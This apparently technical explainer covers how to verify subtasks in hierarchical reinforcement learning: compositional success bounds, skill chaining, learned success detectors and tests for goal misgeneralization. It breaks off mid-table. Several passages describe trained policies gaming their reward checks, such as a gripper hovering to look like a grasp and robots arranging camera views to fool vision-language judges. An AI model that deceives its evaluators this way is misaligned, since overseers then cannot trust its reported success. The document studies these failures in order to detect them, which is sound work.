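The proof takes the subtasks in order. The first succeeds with probability at least p₁, and success leaves the agent in the second subtask's entry set. The second succeeds with probability at least p₂ from every state in that set, whichever one the first subtask reaches. Both therefore succeed with probability at least p₁p₂, and repeating this step extends the bound to a sequence of any length. Multiplying the probabilities does not require independence because p₂ is a worst case over starting states,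 whereas the 5% in the previous calculation was an average.

#### The labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested the framework on a labyrinth of rooms, some containing lava, with a separate subtask for crossing each room. The agent had to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95, and touching lava counted as failure. In the grid version, each action had a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action.

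An optimisation step calculated the lowest subtask success probabilities that would meet the 0.95 target. The first solution was the short route through the lava rooms, which needed only four subtasks, two with a success probability of about 0.97 and two close to 1. After each round of training, Neary and colleagues ran the subtask 300 times from random entry states to estimate its success rate. The subtask for one lava room was still at 0.88 after its full training budget of 500,000 steps. Replanning then gave a longer route that avoided the lava, and the agent met the target after the subtasks for that route were trained. The model's predictions closely matched the measured success rate of the whole agent.

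The planner again changed route when the agent saw only a small image of its surroundings. The difficult subtask reached 0.94, for a predicted total of 0.91. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball with realistic physics, and both entry and exit conditions required the ball to be within 0.5 metres of a set point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The speed limit is needed because a ball that arrives too fast may be out of control before the next policy can slow it down.

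Neary and colleagues also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and reused the trained subtask policies. Without any training or testing in the fourth labyrinth, the model predicted that these policies would meet the 0.95 target there. This reuse depends on each room behaving as it did before. That is easy to arrange in a simulator, but a corridor in another building may have a different floor or lighting.

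#### Gaps between the theorem and the test

Three hundred runs can show that a subtask is inadequate, but they are a weak basis for a guarantee. A measured success rate of 0.88 has a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.91, well below the required 0.97. However, five subtasks in sequence need success rates of about 0.99 each to reach 0.95 overall. Even 297 successes in 300 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.971 to 0.997. If all five subtasks were at the bottom of that range, which is unlikely, the whole task would succeed only 86% of the time. A simple way to get 95% confidence in the overall success rate is to allow each of the five estimates a 1% chance of being too high. Each subtask then needs about 450 runs without a failure.

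The theorem also requires a bound that holds for every entry state, whereas runs from random entry states measure an average. If a subtask always succeeds from nine of its ten entry states and succeeds 80% of the time from the tenth, its average is 98%. But if the earlier subtask always ends in the tenth state, the actual success rate is 80%. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, especially in the ball version, which has infinitely many entry states, though they found them good enough for planning. Using the entry states that the upper level produces would make the estimates more realistic, but it would still not provide the worst case that the proof requires.

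The most important assumption for unintended completion is that a mechanism reliably recognises the exit condition. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original framework, in which the agent observes the full state, so recognition is straightforward. The 2023 paper extends the framework to agents with partial observations and explicitly assumes that such a mechanism exists.

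Suppose instead that an inspector estimates p by counting completion signals. If each of five subtasks signals completion in 99% of runs, the inspector predicts that the whole task will succeed 95% of the time. But that figure is only how often the agent sends all five signals. If 5% of the signals are false, each subtask really succeeds about 94% of the time and, with independent errors, all five succeed in only about 74% of episodes. Counting the judge's acceptances avoids this mistake, provided that the agent in use stops at the same points as in the test.

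### Preconditions and effects

Where an exit condition has to fit an entry condition, the inspector needs to know both where a subtask really ends and where the next can really start. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, describe an option by these two properties. Its *precondition* is its entry condition. Its *image* from a set of starting states is the set of all states in which it might end. If the agent starts somewhere in a set Z, it can certainly carry out option o₁ and then o₂ only if

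Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I₂

where I₁ and I₂ are the two entry sets and Im(Z, o₁) is the image. Konidaris and colleagues prove that repeating this check along a plan is both necessary and sufficient to establish whether the agent can carry out the whole plan. It is not enough for the image to overlap the next entry set. In one of their diagrams, an option sometimes ends inside the next one's entry set and sometimes outside it, so the planner has no link between the two.

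Konidaris and colleagues used this approach on a physical robot that had to get a bottle from a cupboard. To predict whether it could pick up the bottle, the robot needed to know whether the cupboard door was open. It learned a test for this from its own sensor data, without being told that the door mattered. An inspector can look for similar conditions in a failing hand-over by comparing the starting states from which the next subtask succeeded with those from which it failed.

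A finite sample of runs cannot prove that one set lies inside another, so in practice the check becomes a probability. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) gives the probability that option o₂ can start straight after o₁. With separate groups of end states, it is

G(o₁, o₂) = Σ P(o₁ ends in s) × P(o₂ can start in s)

summed over the groups s. Suppose that the robot in the constructed example can start going down from 99% of the states at the top of the stairs, from 60% of those against the wall, and from none at the loading dock. The total is 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0, or about 97%.

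Both factors can be learned from the recorded runs because, as *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) explains, the precondition is a classifier and the effect is an estimated distribution of end states. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019) builds a planning model this way and discards low-probability transitions, which keeps the model small. An inspector should keep those transitions, because a loading dock that accounts for 1% of endings is what the test is meant to find.

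#### Endings that depend on the start

These calculations are simplest for *subgoal options*, which end in the same distribution of states wherever they begin. Many options don't do this, such as Konidaris and colleagues' example of "walk through the door you are facing", which ends in a different room for each door. They suggest splitting it into one option per door, so that each ends consistently.

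An inspector can check for this by comparing the end states reached from different groups of starts. If the end states differ between groups, the overall end-state distribution depends on the mixture of starts in the test and will not predict what happens when the upper level uses another mixture. The inspector then needs a separate table of the subtask's results for each group.

Some options change only part of the state. Picking up a cup, for example, should change only the positions of the cup and the arm. Konidaris and colleagues call the list of variables that an option changes its *mask*, and use it to work out which facts remain true afterwards. An inspector can use the same kind of list to find side effects, by writing down which variables the subtask should change and comparing every recorded variable at the start and end of each run. This would catch a vase that moved during "carry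 the box", even without a rule about vases, as long as the log recorded the vase's position.

A successful hand-over does not show that the earlier subtask ended acceptably. If the entry check for "go down" were a camera that detected a drop in floor level, it might accept the loading dock too. G would then be close to 1 even though the robot would drive off the edge.

### When the entry condition is learned

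In *skill chaining*, the agent first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby, along with a classifier for the states from which that option succeeds (its entry region). It then learns a second option that targets this region, and works backwards until an entry region includes the starting state. Each option should then end where the following one can succeed, because it was trained to do so.

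*Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues, explains why the chain can break during training. When an option succeeds, the classifier for its entry region receives a positive example from an area it already accepts, so the boundary hardly moves, but a failure adds a negative example from inside the region, which often shrinks it. The previous option may then finish where it always did but outside its target. Its policy has to change, its own success rate falls and its entry region shrinks, which causes the same problem for the option before it.

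Their remedy uses two classifiers for each option. An optimistic one marks where the agent may try the option, and a pessimistic one marks only the states where success is very likely, which the previous option then aims to reach. They also train each policy to reach any chosen point in its target region, so that it can adapt when the region moves. Finally, they add a learned model of how the robot's actions affect its state. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, each of these changes made the chain more reliable on average over five training runs.

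Bagaria and colleagues measure a chain's reliability by multiplying the success rates of all its options, counting an option as successful when the robot reaches that option's own target region. The resulting probabilities were small even for the better chains, but they apply to a robot that follows a fixed sequence. In use, the upper level can choose again after a miss, so the robot can still reach the goal.

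This measure depends on the entry classifiers being right. If a classifier accepted states from which the next option could not succeed, the previous option would get credit for reaching them, and the product would overestimate how well the chain works. Running the next option from those states would reveal the mistake. States that the optimistic classifier accepts and the pessimistic one rejects are good states from which to start extra runs, because the boundary is least certain there.

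A reliable hand-over can still lead to an inefficient route, as with Dietterich's two doors. When the agent picked its targets at random from states where the next option had succeeded before, it sometimes chose one beyond the final goal, and the robot overshot. Choosing targets by their value for the whole journey corrected this.

### Subgoal testing during training

Some agents run a version of the test while they learn. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Konidaris and colleagues, 2019) presents Hierarchical Actor-Critic, called HAC in the threshold experiments above. The method relies heavily on hindsight relabelling, but relabelling alone does not constrain the upper level's value estimates for subgoals that are out of reach, so those estimates may be far too high.

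HAC therefore tests 30% of the subgoals that the upper level proposes, which produces the testing transitions mentioned earlier. During a test, the lower level follows its current policy exactly, without exploration noise. If it does not reach the subgoal within its limit of H steps, the upper level receives a penalty of −H, and nothing that happens afterwards counts towards the value of that choice. The effect depends on the subgoal:

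- if it is too far away for any policy to reach in H steps, its estimated value falls towards −H;
- if the current policy can reach it, testing has little or no effect;
- if a better policy could reach it but the current one can't, its value ends up between the two, usually closer to the higher one because there are many more relabelled records than tests.

Levy and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, using three-level agents on a simulated robot arm and a four-legged robot. Without testing, the upper levels learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in time, and estimated the values of those subgoals as high. When the agent penalised every miss, including those made with exploration noise, it also did much worse. They think this is because noise makes distant subgoals look less achievable than they are, so the upper levels choose subgoals that are too close.

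The second comparison gives a practical reason to switch off exploration before testing a subtask. In HAC, each level picks a random action 20% of the time when it explores, so the chance that a ten-step attempt contains no random action is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With exploration on, the test would mostly measure how well the policy recovers from random disturbances.

Subgoal testing checks whether the lower level satisfied a completion condition, whose thresholds Levy and colleagues set by hand. It detects plain failure but not unintended completion, because a policy that exploited a loose condition would pass every test. The tests still produce useful records, because they start from states that the upper level actually produced. An inspector can save those states, run the frozen policy from them again, and have an independent judge assess the results.

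### Keeping end states within reach of the next policy

When a hand-over fails, the designer can train the next policy to handle more starting states or train the earlier one to end in a narrower range of states. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) argues that the first approach becomes harder as the chain gets longer. A policy that accepts a wider range of starting states usually produces a wider range of end states, so each later policy has more to handle. In furniture assembly, for example, a robot can attach one table leg correctly while pushing the others across the workspace. The attachment counts as complete, but the next policy has to find a leg that could be almost anywhere.

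Their method, T-STAR, does both. It trains each policy on the end states of the one before, and also trains a network, the *discriminator*, to recognise good starting states for each subtask. The discriminator learns to give values near 1 to states from which the subtask has succeeded and values near 0 to states in which the previous subtask ended. The previous policy then receives an extra reward when it succeeds:

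extra reward = λ × D(s)

where s is the end state, D is the next subtask's discriminator, and λ sets the size of the reward. Among the endings that count as success, the policy therefore learns to prefer those that resemble a good start for the next subtask.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that assembled a table and a chair, each in four subtasks. They compared it with policy sequencing, an earlier method that only widens the range of starting states. In the results below, "progress" means the average share of the four subtasks completed.

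| Furniture | Method | Average progress | All four subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Policy sequencing | 0.63 | 59% |
| Table | T-STAR | 0.90 | 87% |
| Chair | Policy sequencing | 0.77 | 0% |
| Chair | T-STAR | 0.89 | 56% |

With policy sequencing, the robot learned the first three steps of building the chair but never finished one. Average progress alone would have made this agent look fairly good. The progress and completion figures don't quite agree, since a robot that never completes the last step can score at most 0.75, so they probably summarise different runs. The progress figures are averages over five training runs with 200 test episodes. For the table with policy sequencing, the standard deviation between training runs was 0.28.

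Two features of the experiment made the hand-over easier than it might be elsewhere. The environment reported whether each part was attached, so the success signal did not depend on a learned detector. The arm also returned to a fixed position after every attachment, so only the furniture parts were in unfamiliar places. Lee and colleagues say the method could in theory work without this reset.

The discriminator can't serve as an independent test of whether an ending is good, because the policy has been trained to score well on it. It also measures what the next policy can handle, which may include endings that a designer would reject.

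To see why their method, T-STAR, helped, Lee and colleagues collected 300 end states of the chair's third subtask at each of four points in training. They plotted the positions and orientations of the furniture parts in two dimensions. As training went on, the end states spread out with policy sequencing but drew closer together with T-STAR. An inspector can make the same plot for any subtask, and end states that spread out are an early warning that the next policy may soon fail. But the projection keeps the directions in which the end states vary most, so a leg attached a few degrees out of line could go unnoticed in the plot.

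## Success detectors that are themselves learned

Lee and colleagues' furniture simulator could show whether each part was attached, but a camera over a real workbench provides only images. When the exact state is unavailable, designers use a *success detector*, a model that estimates from images or video whether a subtask is complete. Its output can serve as the reward during training, the completion signal in use, or both. The subtask then counts as complete whenever the model classifies it as complete, and nobody can tell from the code when that will be.

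Hand-written conditions contain mistakes too, even when they have access to the exact state. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the success checks of 142 simulated robot tasks. A language model compared each check with the task's instruction and built scenes in which the two might disagree, and a separate model judged pictures of those scenes without seeing the code. Song and colleagues found 61 errors, 40 of which let unfinished work pass. One check counted lifting a bottle by 3 cm as success, although the instruction was to shake it. They could trace each error to a line of code and repair it, but a learned detector has no such line, so its errors have to be found by testing it on examples.

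### From goal images to yes-or-no questions

The simplest learned detector is an image classifier. The designer collects pictures of the finished task and of unfinished attempts, and trains a network to output the probability that a new picture shows the finished task. The subtask counts as complete when this probability passes a threshold. This saves the designer from writing a rule about brick heights, but the network may use any feature that separates the two sets of pictures. If the arm was on the left in every picture of a finished task, the network might output a high probability whenever the arm is on the left, even if the task is unfinished.

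Krakovna and colleagues include a case from 2017 in which researchers used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated gripper to grasp a ball. The gripper learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips could not see the gap, so the reward model learned from mistaken judgements.

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) gave a short video to a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text, and asked it whether the robot had completed a named task. In one experiment, a robot arm inserted gears of three sizes into a basket or removed them, making six tasks in total. Du and colleagues trained one model for all six and compared it with six image classifiers, one per task. An episode counted as a success only if the task looked unfinished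 at the start and finished at the end, so a gear that had been in place all along did not count as a successful insertion.

The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the six tasks. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of successes the detector accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Image classifiers | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
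| Same camera as in training | 97–99% | 82–96% |
| Different camera | 51–86% | 76–91% |
| Extra objects in view | 72–94% | 82–96% |

The specialised classifiers were better on every task with the original camera, but the one for inserting the large gear fell from 99.1% to 50.9%, no better than guessing, when the camera changed. The first row also makes both methods look better than they are, because that test set contained all the training episodes and only 2,076 new ones.

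In a simulated house, the vision-language model's balanced accuracy was 83% on new episodes of tasks it had been trained on, but 59% on new tasks. People scored only about 88% in this setting because they sometimes disagreed about whether a task was done.

### Why a good test score can mislead

Suppose a detector accepts 90% of successful attempts and wrongly accepts 5% of failed ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. The next table, a constructed example, shows how reliable its signals are when a policy makes 1,000 attempts.

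| Attempts that really succeed | Correct signals | False signals | Share of signals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The detector is the same in every row. When successes are rare, even a small share of the failures outnumbers them. Test sets often contain about as many successes as failures, as in the first row, but a policy at the start of training is closer to the last row. In a hierarchical agent, this early stage can last longest for later subtasks because the agent seldom reaches them in a good starting state.

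In the last row, the detector reports a success rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. An inspector who knows both error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%

This does not identify the false signals, so the 49 failures still earn a reward. It also stops working if either error rate changes.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for an open vision-language model trained on 52,598 episode records and tested on 268 new episodes, all from one model of robot arm. If the detector makes errors equally often on successes and failures, and the true success rate is 2%, then about 29% of the episodes it accepts would be real successes.

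A success detector's test score is usually based on a single judgement of each finished attempt. If the agent checks the detector repeatedly and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false acceptance grows with each check, as it did with the taxi's labelling function. An inspector should therefore measure the error rate using the agent's stopping rule.

### Detectors on unfamiliar robots

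A detector's score also depends on how closely the test resembles its training data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, covering tasks such as household chores, picking objects from bins, and assembly. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, whereas many earlier benchmarks used staged failures or altered recordings.

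The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, ranging from 0.90 on one source to 0.60 on two others. One of those two was a set of assembly tasks with close-fitting parts, on which no detector scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues found that detectors did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. Completion conditions for grasping and inserting also depend on contact. The general-purpose models tested were fairly small or old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so stronger ones may do better.

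Five of the detectors had been trained specifically to recognise robot failures. All five scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, though two of the differences were tiny. One of the five, *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), was trained on failures made by altering successful runs. It scored 0.85 on a test set made in a similar way, but only 0.60 on average over the eleven sources from outside its own project. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.64 on those eleven.

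Navasardyan and colleagues also explain how a poor detector can have a good published score. The RoboFAC detector had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On 60 attempts of the same kind, half of them successes, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. An inspector therefore needs both error rates and the number of successes and failures behind them.

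### Training against the detector

So far, the detector has not influenced the attempts it classifies. Once its output is used as the reward, training makes the attempts it accepts more common, including any failures among them. The 5% error rate in the constructed example was an average over the failures in the test set, and the policy can learn to produce the kinds of failure that the detector accepts.

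Suppose that the detector always accepts a hand held in front of the ball, and that this pose makes up 5% of the failures in the test set. An early policy that grasps the ball in 2% of attempts, and whose failures have the same mixture as the test set's, earns an average reward of 0.067. A policy that always grasps the ball earns 0.90, because the detector misses a tenth of successes. A policy that always holds the pose earns 1.0. The optimal policy therefore never grasps the ball, but its logged success rate is 100%. The detector would still score 92.5% on the original test set.

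If each failure instead had an independent 5% chance of passing, every kind of failure would earn 0.05 on average, and the agent could earn more only by succeeding. Both detectors have the same test score, but an inspector can tell them apart by collecting several runs of each kind of failure and checking whether the false acceptances are concentrated in a few kinds.

#### Perceived and true success

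*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitation on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm. The robots started with random behaviour, and their only reward was a vision-language model's running estimate of progress, made from video and a one-line description of the task. The policies were not trained on the true reward, so it served as an independent measure. For each task, the paper plots *perceived success*, the average of the highest progress estimate in each run, against *true success*, the average of the highest true reward.

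Failed tasks fell into two groups. In one, perceived success was high but true success was low, because the policy had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored as progress. In the other, both were low, so the model had scored the failure correctly but its reward had been too weak or noisy for the policy to learn from. Failures with the general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) were mostly of the first kind, while those with SOLE-R1, which Schroeder and colleagues trained for this purpose, were mostly of the second. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini.

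Schroeder and colleagues also sorted errors by hand. They classed 42% of GPT-5's errors and 9% of SOLE-R1's as detecting a success that the images contradicted. The review covered 100 runs across all methods, so the figure for any one model may rest on few cases. In some of these errors, a model mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Policies learned to arrange the camera or the objects to produce such views, much as the 2017 gripper misled human judges.

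Each model measures perceived success on its own scale, which complicates the comparison. A model that scores almost anything highly would appear exploited even if the policy had learned nothing. An inspector can check for this by also scoring the untrained policy. If perceived success rises during training while true success stays flat, the policy has learned to exploit the detector's errors.

SOLE-R1 also gives its progress estimate as reward at every step, rather than rewarding only new progress. An agent that stays in a state wrongly scored as half done therefore keeps receiving reward, as with the brick held in the air. Schroeder and colleagues tried potential-based shaping and found the simpler reward sufficient, but they warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar conditions.

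### Requiring more confidence

A vision-language model can usually give a probability for the answer "yes", so the designer can set the threshold for success above 50%. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW* with a success detector for a robot arm. They first trained a model to generate video of what would happen if the arm took given actions. The policy then practised in this simulator, and the attempts that the detector classified as successful were used for further training.

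When Guo and colleagues asked the detector for a direct yes or no, it classified too many failed attempts as successes. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, and compared the two rules on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

| Hand label | Direct answer: accepted | Direct answer: rejected | Above 0.8: accepted | Above 0.8: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
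| Success (22 attempts) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure (18 attempts) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The higher threshold removed six of the eight false acceptances and five of the fifteen correct ones, raising the share of acceptances that were correct from 65% (15 of 23) to 83% (10 of 12). These figures are rough because there were so few attempts. The higher threshold accepted 2 of 18 failures (11%), with a 95% interval of about 3% to 33%.

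Missed successes did little harm here, because the simulator produced 500 attempts per task in each round and each rejected success removed only one example. After two rounds, the average success rate on five real tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy trained on real successes alone. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy with the looser rule, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed. A detector with a fair number of errors was evidently still useful for selecting data, perhaps because a policy has far less opportunity to exploit those errors in two rounds of selection than in thousands of rewarded attempts.

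Missed successes do more harm when the detector's output is used as the reward. An agent early in training that succeeds in 2% of its attempts would be rewarded for fewer than half of those successes under the stricter threshold. If the error rates in the table still held, only about 8% of the accepted attempts would be real successes, so raising the threshold does not remove the base-rate problem.

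A higher threshold also does not stop exploitation if the model gives high scores to the failures it accepts. Schroeder and colleagues found that policies obtained high-confidence reports of success from the general-purpose models. In the constructed example, if the model gave a score of 0.99 to an image of a hand in front of the ball, that image would pass a threshold of 0.8 as well as one of 0.5.

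The designer can also require the detector's positive verdict to persist before counting it as a success. Song and colleagues' repaired checks count a success only after its conditions have held for one second, which excludes a stack of blocks that is already toppling. The delay adds little overhead, but a policy that can hold a deceptive pose will still pass.

### Extra views

A second camera would have shown that the 2017 gripper was not holding the object, if the detector had combined the two views correctly. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to put grapes in a box but never closed its jaws. The grapes appeared to be between the jaws from one camera, but two others showed them on the table. The model received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded. They found similar errors in other runs, where the model identified something as unclear but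 still classified the attempt as a success. However, they read only a small share of the errors and do not present this as a statistical result.

Classifying each camera's view separately, and reporting success only when every view is classified as a success, would prevent one misleading view from outweighing the others. It would also reject real successes whenever one camera was blocked. The detector would need labelled examples from each new camera position, as the drop in performance of Du and colleagues' classifiers suggests.

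For outcomes that depend on contact, a different type of sensor may be more useful than another image. Four of the sources in FailBench include force measurements or sound, but none of the detectors used them. Song and colleagues repaired checks that had relied on the command sent to a gripper to decide whether it was holding an object. One of the original checks accepted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above the stand. The repaired checks use the force between the gripper and the object instead.

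Navasardyan and colleagues also improved accuracy without adding cameras by cropping the images. One call to a model chose the part of the image needed to judge the outcome, and a second call judged only that part. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and it worsened results on four of the fourteen sources. It also hides everything outside the chosen area, so a detector that looks only at the box and its target would miss the broken vase.

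### Exploited runs as new examples

Once an inspector has found failures that the detector accepts, the obvious repair is to label them as failures and retrain the detector. An experiment by Schroeder and colleagues supports this. They trained a version of SOLE-R1 without realistic unsuccessful runs, using only successful runs and copies of them with parts of the video reversed. Policies exploited this version much more often. A reversed success shows an object moving away from its goal, but not a gripper hovering beside a handle without pulling it.

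Someone has to notice each exploit before it can be repaired, and the policy may find another after the detector is retrained. Retraining the detector also changes the reward in the middle of training, so rewards stored from earlier runs are out of date until the new detector rescores those runs.

A person has to separate successes from failures in the policy's own runs before the detector is trained on them, at least for the runs that the detector scores highly. Labelling every run a failure saves labour and is roughly accurate at first, but as the policy improves, more of its successes enter the training set as failures and the detector learns to reject them. Training on one collection of failures can also make a detector worse elsewhere, as the results for the five specialised detectors show. After each repair, the inspector should run the old test set again as well as the new cases.

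### A second detector and human labels

Another defence is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only to score recorded runs, much as Leike and colleagues scored agents with a hidden performance function. If the success rate rises when measured with the first detector but not with the second, the policy may be exploiting the first. Scoring a sample of runs is cheap. Chen puts the computing cost of his detector at about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video preparation.

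The second detector helps only if it makes different errors. Navasardyan and colleagues measured this for each pair of detectors by dividing the number of attempts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. For the two best detectors, the result was 0.27. If both make the same number of errors, each shares about 43% of its errors with the other. The three strongest detectors were all wrong on 134 attempts, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. These were ordinary attempts, and the benchmark does not measure whether a policy trained against one detector would find errors that the second shares more or less often.

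Combining detectors into one reward is less useful. A majority vote of the three strongest scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and took about three times as much compute. Combining them also leaves no independent detector to check the result.

People can check both detectors by reviewing a sample of runs at intervals during training. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for a model that judges software agents. For each of 16 applications, three people scored 30 runs that the model had accepted and 30 that it had rejected, without seeing the model's scores. Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of the 480 rejected runs, 25 were full successes. Accepted and rejected runs did not occur equally often in practice, so the results had to be weighted, like those for the groups of end states in the stairs example.

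A full audit takes a lot of work to repeat, but a small one is enough to detect a collapse in the detector's precision. Suppose a person judges ten randomly chosen accepted runs at each stage of training. The chance of finding four or more wrong acceptances is about 0.1% if 95% of acceptances are right, and above 99% if only 27% are. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would require hundreds of runs.

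The sample has to come from the current policy, because the kinds of failure change as the policy learns. The people judging it should also have a view or a measurement that the detector lacks. If they see only what the detector's camera shows, they could accept the hovering gripper as a successful grasp, as people did in 2017.

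## Changing the surroundings to find out what a subtask policy pursues

A subtask policy can pass every test on familiar states and still pursue the wrong goal. If a green lamp hangs over the loading door in every familiar run, judging 5,000 of those runs instead of 500 would measure the success rate more precisely but would not show whether the policy was following the lamp or the door. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*. To resolve it, an inspector has to build surroundings where the lamp and the door are apart.

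A policy can complete a task without following the instruction it was given. *CAST* (2025) describes a navigation policy that largely ignored its instructions but could still "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions was enough. It struggled when it had to find a particular object.

### Coins, lines and keys

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a policy keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the policy does nothing sensible, and from a mistake in the reward, which a policy can exploit to score well. A policy with a misgeneralized goal scores badly, even though the reward may be correct.

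Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels did far better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

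The agent might have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so "go to the line" would have been the wrong name for the subtask in most of them.

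In a third experiment, which is closer to the subject of subgoals, the agent collected keys that each opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory. A log that counted "get a key" as a subtask would have shown excellent results despite this behavior.

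### What later studies added

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often training must separate the right goal from the wrong one. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can do badly at the right one. They built three mazes for a simulated mouse and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training.

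| What the mouse should do | What it may learn instead | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

A small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough, because training is never perfect. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can end with such a policy. Including 2% helped a lot in CoinRun, but it is not a safe general rule. An inspector should still test a policy whose training included a few distinguishing levels.

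Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested policies on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some policies reached the cheese in some positions but not others. Testing a policy with the target in only one new place can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about what the policy pursues.

It is hard to predict which feature a policy will follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. Shape influenced these choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and used only one type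 of network, so neither result necessarily holds in general.

Most of these agents had learned two goals in sequence, and features of the first still attracted them after training on the second. This matters for hierarchical agents because designers often reuse subtask policies. If a "reach the door" policy began as a "reach the charger" policy, it may still be pursuing the charger.

### The test procedure

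1. List the features that coincided with the subgoal in training, such as its colour, shape, position and neighbouring objects, and the direction of travel. Include the goals of any earlier training.
2. Build states in which these features are apart. Vary their positions, so that the policy does not choose one merely because it is closer.
3. Freeze the policy, switch off exploration, and use the same starting states and random seeds in every version.
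4. Record which feature the policy reaches first, including "none", and record the completion signal separately.
5. Compare the versions start by start.
6. Remove the feature that the policy seems to prefer, and see whether it can then reach the intended one.

The fourth step prevents the common mistake of assuming that a policy does very little because it rarely completes its assigned task. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested *vision-language-action models*, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. When one robot received an empty instruction, it completed the task assigned to the episode only 6.5% of the time. But when the researchers checked all ten tasks, they found that it had completed one of them in 63% of episodes.

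A policy that ignores the coin will also sometimes run into it by accident, which can look like a choice. To estimate how often this would happen, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this estimate implied, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

### A door, a colour and a corner

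In this constructed example, a robot has learned "reach the door" in rooms where the door was always green and in the north-east corner. It may be heading for the door, for anything green, or for the corner. The inspector runs the frozen policy from the same 100 starting states in five versions of the room, two of which have a plain green panel on the wall.

| Room | Door | Green panel | Empty corner | None of these |
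|---|---|---|---|---|
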